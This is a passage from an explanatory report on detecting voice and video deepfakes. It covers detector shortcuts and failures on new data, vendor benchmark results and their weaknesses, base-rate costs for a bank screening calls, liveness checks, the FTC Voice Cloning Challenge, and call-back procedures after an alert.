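BitMind did much better on videos from research collections. Its AUC was 0.918 on GenVidBench, a set of AI-generated videos, and its model for videos of people reached 0.9985 on Celeb-DF v2, an older set of face swaps. All these figures come from a company testing its own product, but they fit Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' finding that people beat detectors on deepfake videos. They also suggest that a near-perfect score on an old collection is weak evidence that a detector will work on the videos people see today.

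### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar recordings

Detectors may fail on new data because they learn shortcuts, such as the exact zeros in the silences of the ASVspoof 2019 fakes. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) looked for other shortcuts by testing the detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST, again trained on ASVspoof 2019, on 28 datasets. It was right more than 90% of the time on ASVspoof 2019 and 2021. On two sets of fakes made with newer methods, its accuracy was 96% and 42%, so the use of newer methods does not by itself explain the failures.

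The detector classified up to 98% of genuine recordings as fake after researchers passed them through a vocoder without changing the words or delivery. It also misclassified 82% of genuine recordings cleaned up with speech-enhancement software and about 91% of those replayed through a loudspeaker. It had apparently learned to detect neural processing and unusual sound quality, which often occur in fakes but can also occur in genuine recordings.

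The vocoder result depends partly on definitions. Zhu and colleagues count speech passed through a vocoder as genuine, while AT-ADD counts it as fake, so no detector can be right under both definitions. The result for enhanced speech is harder to dismiss, and it supports what Wang and colleagues suspected, that neural noise reduction can leave traces like those of a fake. Shortcuts also affect tests on images. Miyachi and Uys note that compression and resolution distorted the results on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated pictures, so a detector could score well there by recognising file quality.

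The fakes are also based on a narrow range of speech. Researchers often make them from studio recordings that others collected to build speech recognisers or synthesisers. Zhu and colleagues found that only three of the 28 datasets used speech from everyday settings, two covered different accents and one concentrated on sounds such as laughter. A detector trained on calm reading may wrongly flag a strong accent or an emotional voice as synthetic. Zhu and colleagues' detector was right only 26% of the time on a Japanese dataset. They attribute this to the unfamiliar language, but the speakers recorded themselves on smartphones, so sound quality may have contributed just as much.

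Another possible cause, according to Wang and colleagues, is that most leading detectors now combine the same few speech models and classifiers. Detectors with such similar designs might share weaknesses. The AT-ADD results are some evidence against this. All five leading entries used self-supervised speech models, but in any pair of them, both entries misjudged only 24 to 46% of the clips that at least one misjudged. Still, combining the entries does not easily fix their errors. A majority vote among the top three scored 89.89%, slightly below the winner alone.

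The speech a model was first trained on may matter more than its design. In *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) compared wav2vec 2.0 with XLSR, a version of it first trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. With the same classifier and the same deepfake training data, the EER on In-the-Wild was 9.03% for wav2vec 2.0 and 2.02% for XLSR. On ASVspoof 5, wav2vec 2.0 did better, with an EER of 7.41% compared with 12.37% for XLSR. Dao and colleagues suspect that wav2vec 2.0 had an advantage there because it was first trained on a collection of audiobooks that was also used to make several of the fakes.

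### Remedies

Training on broader data is the obvious remedy, and it usually helps. Dao and colleagues started with a detector trained only on ASVspoof 5. They then added MLAAD, which contains fakes in 23 languages, and finally ASVspoof 2019 and a collection of genuine studio speech. Its EERs changed as follows:

| Test recordings | ASVspoof 5 only | With MLAAD | With all additions |
|---|---|---|---|
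| In-the-Wild | 3.96% | 2.02% | 1.21% |
| ASVspoof 2021 calls, pauses removed | 11.28% | 8.21% | 5.21% |
| Fake-or-Real | 4.38% | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 4.73% | 12.37% | 11.46% |

The In-the-Wild figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers used that collection to validate them during training. The other gains don't have this problem, but the extra data more than doubled the error rate on ASVspoof 5.

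Adding MLAAD made the detector less accurate only on compressed recordings. On uncompressed ones, it reduced the EER from 0.95% to 0.53%, while the EER on the worst codec was 32.32%. When Dao and colleagues plotted how the detector represented recordings internally, those from the same dataset clustered together, and genuine ASVspoof 5 speech had moved towards the fakes. The detector had partly learned to recognise where a recording came from. Anyone adding new data should therefore retest the detector on the old kinds of recording, including compressed ones.

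A small amount of well-chosen training data can improve a detector substantially. MLAAD includes about eight hours of fake Spanish speech, and adding MLAAD to the training data cut the EER on a Spanish test from 17.90% to 2.98%. MLAAD contains no Chinese, and the EER on a Chinese test fell only from 27.23% to 23.54%. This suggests that the Spanish examples caused the larger improvement on the Spanish test, though two languages are too few to be sure. Wang and colleagues also describe research in which detectors trained on a carefully selected part of a dataset did as well as or better than those trained on all of it.

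BitMind addresses this problem by constantly retraining its detector. It runs an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for producing new fakes and others for detecting them, and it uses the results to build each version of its product. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions on a fixed set of images and videos. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos. The fakes came from generators that were absent from the oldest version's training data, but later versions may have been trained on fakes from some of those generators. The gains support regular updates, but they don't show that the newest version can detect fakes from a generator that was absent from its own training data.

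Retraining takes time and needs many labelled recordings. Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026), in *ICLAD*, instead tried giving a general-purpose AI model a few examples to compare with each new recording. Their software checks whether the recording resembles the training data of an ordinary detector. If it does, that detector classifies it. If not, the software finds the five most similar genuine recordings and the five most similar fakes in a labelled pool, and passes them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new recording. Gemini has already written arguments for and against each example being genuine, then reconsidered them after being given the correct answer. It follows the same steps for the new recording, without being given the answer, and then gives a verdict.

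This method raised macro-F1 on In-the-Wild from the ordinary detector's 0.674 to 0.777. On SpoofCeleb, another collection of speech from outside the studio, macro-F1 rose from 0.334 to 0.665. A detector that gave every clip the same label would score about 0.33 on a balanced test. On the audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024, macro-F1 rose from 0.367 to 0.550, but accuracy was only 55%. The method did worse than the ordinary detector on more familiar material, with macro-F1 falling from 0.798 to 0.593 on MLAAD.

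Chou and colleagues did this work at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Half of their labelled pool came from the same collection as the recordings under test, so the model had relevant examples to use. A bank facing a new kind of fake would first have to find and label some examples. The model also generates explanations of its verdicts, which could help an investigator, but an explanation can be plausible even when the verdict is wrong. It classified one genuine speaker as fake partly because the recording contained no lip smacks, tongue clicks or swallowing.

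## Choosing and using a detector against fraud

Suppose a bank receives a million calls and fraudsters use cloned voices on 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000. If the bank's detector misses 3.3% of clones and wrongly flags 3.3% of genuine callers, as team T27's did on ASVspoof 5, it catches about 97 clones and flags about 33,000 genuine callers, so only one alert in 342 is correct. On the In-the-Wild clips, T27's error rate was 13.4%. At that rate, the detector would catch 87 clones and flag about 134,000 genuine callers, and only one alert in about 1,550 would be correct.

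The bank can raise the base rate, the share of checked calls that are fake, by choosing which calls to check. Suppose it runs the detector only when a caller asks to pay someone new or to move a large sum, and 1 in 100 of those callers is using a cloned voice. With the same 3.3% error rate, one alert in four or five would then be correct.

The base rate also changes the ASVspoof cost function, which gave the false positive rate a weight of 1.90 on the assumption that 5% of recordings are fake. With 1 fake in 10,000 and the same costs for each error, the weight becomes:

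(0.9999 × 1) / (0.0001 × 10) ≈ 1,000

A detector that misses 3.3% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 3.3% of genuine callers then has a cost of about 33, compared with 1.0 for accepting every call. A bank that turned away every flagged caller would therefore be far better off with no detector. Even a detector that caught every clone would need a false positive rate below 0.1% to be better than accepting every call.

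That result depends on the assumption that a missed clone costs only ten times as much as a false positive. If the bank phones flagged callers back instead of turning them away, a false positive may take only a few minutes of staff time. If a missed clone costs 10,000 times as much as that time, the weight falls to about 1 and the detector's cost to 0.066. The same detector can therefore be worthless or very useful, depending on what the bank does after an alert.

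### Comparing commercial detectors

Vendors often advertise about 99% accuracy, measured on their own recordings. Podonos, a start-up that evaluates voice software, ran eight detectors on the same 4,524 short clips in May 2026 for its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. Half of the clips were genuine, and the fakes came from current speech generators. Podonos keeps the labels private and uses each product's default threshold, so its results avoid the main weakness of the equal error rate (EER).

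Resemble AI's detector was right 98.1% of the time, Aurigin's 96.8%, Hive's 83.5% and Reality Defender's 71.3%. Reality Defender's wrongly flagged as fake 53.7% of the genuine clips it scored, and it returned no verdict on 17.2% of all clips. Four open-source detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 were right 48% to 63% of the time, and one of them labeled every clip fake.

Podonos has since published four more rounds. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, give the results for October, when the list had grown to 28 systems and 13 of them reached at least 95%, up from two in May. The three work for Neural Defend, the company in first place. The last column below applies some of the October error rates to the illustrative bank with 1 clone in 10,000 calls:

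| Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Alerts per clone caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11 |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 41 |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 71 |
| Aurigin | 98.21% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 244 |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 645 |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | 346 |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 5,571 |

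The last column is a rough guide, because Podonos rounds its error rates and its clips are not phone calls. But it shows that a bank can learn little from a detector's accuracy on a balanced test. Pindrop's detector is much more accurate than Hive's, yet a bank using it would have to review almost twice as many alerts for each clone it caught. In return, the bank would catch 96 clones out of 100 instead of 70.

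After the May round, Zohaib Ahmed, Resemble AI's chief executive, argued that a missed deepfake is a fraud event, so voice-fraud teams should look for the lowest workable false negative rate. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reports that Podonos also rated Resemble's product best for fraud screening for this reason. In May, Resemble's detector missed 1.4% of fakes and flagged 2.5% of genuine clips, while Aurigin's missed 5.0% and flagged 1.5%. For the illustrative bank, Resemble's would catch about four more clones and raise about 10,000 more false alerts, or roughly 2,800 for each extra clone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much money would have been stolen with each clone and how much it costs to check an alert. Ahmed (2026) also notes in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results* that customers can often change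 the threshold, so neither product has to be used at its default.

### Can vendors adapt to the test?

Vendors could have seen the test clips beforehand, because Podonos has used the same ones since May. For the June round of its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Podonos invited vendors to download the audio, run their detectors on it and send in the answers. Only the labels are private, and vendors may be able to work them out. Selvarajan and colleagues report that all the genuine clips come from three public speech collections, so a vendor could match clips to the originals and assume that the rest are fake. A detector trained on those collections might also recognise the genuine voices without anyone intending it.

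The audio may have been available even longer, because DFBench (2025), an earlier public benchmark, also consists of 4,524 unlabelled files in the same six formats. The two sets may be different, though.

Podonos now limits each vendor to one submission a month, but vendors see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, so they can keep disappointing results private. None of this shows that any vendor cheated, and three errors in 4,524 clips is an excellent result if it was obtained fairly. Testing the detector on new clips would help show whether it was. The October ranking also compares new products with old ones, because its figures for Hive and Reality Defender date from May.

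Podonos has business ties with the industry it tests. Venture investors fund it, and its *Benchmarking Chatterbox Turbo* describes an evaluation of a speech generator made by Resemble AI, whose detectors led the first three rounds. Selvarajan and colleagues report that some of the test's fakes come from an earlier Chatterbox model. This may give Resemble an advantage on those clips. These ties are a reason to look for other evidence, but not to dismiss the results.

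Open-source detectors can also perform better than the May results suggest. In the October round, a model from Pella Research that anyone can download scored 95.8%, slightly ahead of Pindrop's commercial product. Most of the other open models still scored below 63%, including two trained on ASVspoof 5.

### What public test sets can show

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) is a leaderboard that combines 14 test sets of public recordings with public labels, including the ASVspoof series and In-the-Wild. Modulate (2026), a vendor of voice software, reports that its detector ranked first on 19 August 2026, with an average EER of 1.104%. At that error rate, the illustrative bank would have to go through about 113 alerts to find each clone.

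Each test set's EER uses a threshold chosen for that set, so the leaderboard also gives a pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all the recordings. In an older version of Speech DF Arena (2025), Whispeak's detector had an average EER of 3.17% but a pooled EER of 8.06%. The pooled figure is closer to what a bank would see, because a bank can't choose a new threshold for each kind of caller. Modulate's detector led on both measures.

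Public labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Selvarajan and colleagues report an EER of 0.14% for Neural Defend's detector on ASVspoof 5, compared with 2.59% for the winning entry in 2024. Detectors have surely improved, but the 2024 teams had to submit their scores without seeing the labels. A vendor today can test its detector against the labels repeatedly and keep the version that does best.

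Using many test sets only partly solves this, because the sets are not independent. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues examined 39 collections in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (2026) and found that many reuse the same genuine speech. A test set that is supposed to be new to a detector can therefore contain voices from its training data. Public tests are still useful for ruling products out, since a detector that does badly on recordings its developers could study will probably do no better on a fraudster's call.

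### Tests on phone calls

Modulate acknowledges that most of the arena's recordings cover a wider range of frequencies than a traditional phone line carries. Podonos has prepared versions of its clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but had not published results for them by the October round.

In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft simulated real fraud more closely by having 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents. The participants improvised around a script, used their own phones and chose among ten speech generators. Some played the fake voice through a loudspeaker into the phone, and others fed it directly into the call.

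At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine speech, the team's preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into a call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. At these rates, about one in 114 of the illustrative bank's alerts would be correct if the fakes were fed directly into calls, and about one in 132 if they were played through a loudspeaker. The calls were staged, and the researchers set the threshold using labels that identified which speech was genuine, so a working bank might well do worse.

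Training detectors on fakes that had already passed through phones improved results considerably and mattered more than model size. A small detector trained on these fakes and on speech altered by vocoders and neural codecs did better than detectors about 90 times as large trained only on ordinary datasets. Buyers should therefore ask whether a vendor trained its product on real phone audio, including replayed fakes.

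A buyer should also ask whether the advertised false positive rate applies to a short clip or to a whole call. Pindrop's system, for example, examines calls in two-second pieces, so a three-minute call contains 90. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, about 60% of genuine calls would trigger at least one. Errors within a call tend to occur together, and software can wait for several suspicious pieces before raising an alert, but the two rates can still differ widely.

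A bank can measure the false positive rate on its own calls without labelling them. If clones are as rare as 1 in 10,000, the share of calls flagged is almost exactly the false positive rate. A trial should include callers whose apps remove background noise, since Zhu and colleagues found that this can make genuine speech look fake. To measure the false negative rate, the bank needs to make fakes. Staff could clone the voices of willing colleagues with several current services, then phone the call centre and play the clones both through a loudspeaker and directly into the call.

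### Live video and identity checks

A fraudster can get a fake face into a video call or identity check in two ways. One is to hold a screen showing the fake up to the camera, but the screen's reflections, edges and pixel pattern may show up in the video and reveal the trick. The other is to install software that poses as a camera and feeds the fake straight into the app. This leaves no screen to detect, so the identity service also has to check that the video comes from a real camera on an untampered device, which a detector that examines only the face doesn't do.

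Some services ask the user to turn their head, blink or read out a number. These liveness prompts stop fraudsters from using a photograph or a pre-recorded video. They are weaker against a live face swap, because the fake face follows the fraudster's own movements. Passing a hand across the face or turning fully to the side may still disrupt the swap, but a user who passes this test has shown only that a live person is responding, and the face may still be fake.

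Independent results for commercial products are much weaker for visual deepfakes than for audio. In DFBench's image test, Resemble AI's system ranked first but caught only 75.4% of the fakes and accepted 94.7% of the real images. Resemble AI's *Benchmarks for Deepfake Detection and Watermarking* (2026) gives better figures for its newer model, which missed 4.3% of fakes in a set of 1,000 images and 2% in a set of 1,000 videos. The newer model may well be better, but the video figures come from the company's own tests.

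*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) compares several commercial image and video detectors and finds that they differ in the kinds of files they accept and how they report results. One product, Deepfake Detector, had an AUC of 0.69 and was right only 49.6% of the time. All these tests used finished files, so an identity service should ask vendors for separate results on fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed into the app, tested at the compression and frame rate of the service's own video.

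### Alternatives to detection

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought other protections as well as detectors in its Voice Cloning Challenge. It announced the competition in November 2023, accepted entries for ten days in January 2024 and named four winners that April. According to the *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), entries had to work at one or more of three stages: before a fraudster can use a clone, during a call, or afterwards, when someone checks a recording. Judges gave up to 50 points for how well an idea would work in practice, 30 for how well it would keep up with new technology and 20 for moving the burden from consumers to companies.

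Two winners proposed detectors. AI Detect, from the small company OmniSpeech, would look for differences between genuine and synthetic voices in apps and devices. Pindrop Security's entry would do the same for phone calls in real time. Both face the base-rate problem and need updates as generators change.

DeFake, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, would prevent cloning rather than detect it. People would add tiny distortions to recordings of their voice before posting them online. Listeners wouldn't notice them, but cloning software would produce a poorer copy. This wouldn't protect recordings that are already public, and a fraudster could still phone the victim and record a clean sample.

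OriginStory, from a team led by Visar Berisha, would prove that a voice is human at the moment of recording. Sensors already built into many devices would measure signals from the speaker's throat and mouth along with the sound, and software would then add a mark to the audio. Because this method checks for a living speaker rather than for traces of synthesis, it doesn't have to keep up with new voice generators. But a missing mark would be weak evidence of a fake until most phones could add one, and a mark would show only that a person spoke, not which person. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) adds that fraudsters may be able to remove or alter watermarks, and suggests that phone makers and carriers could instead verify which device a call comes from.

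According to the FTC, the three smaller entrants shared $35,000 in prizes, while Pindrop was too large to qualify for prize money. That sum is very little for ideas that would need the cooperation of phone makers or carriers. Pindrop has the clearest later record. It is the only winner listed on the Podonos leaderboard, where its detector was 95.05% accurate in 2026.

### After an alert

The simplest response to an alert is to end the call and phone the customer back on a number the bank already holds. Staff should not use the number on the screen, which a fraudster can fake, or one the caller supplies. If the customer answers and confirms the request, the bank has lost only a few minutes. Calling back fails if the fraudster has taken over the customer's phone number, so a bank should be wary of numbers that changed recently.

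Call-backs for the illustrative bank's 33,000 false alerts would take 2,750 hours of work at five minutes each. The bank can reduce this by calling back only when a flagged caller asks for something a fraudster could profit from. A caller who asks for the branch's opening hours, for example, needs no further check.

The same steps should apply to large or unusual payments even when the detector raises no alert, because it will miss some clones. A company can also require a second person to approve these payments. That person has to check the request independently, since a colleague who has been fooled will vouch for it sincerely. If Fideuram's finance department had first phoned the law firm on a number from the bank's own records, it would probably have reached the real lawyer. These rules have to apply to senior staff too, because fraudsters choose to imitate the people who could otherwise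 waive them.
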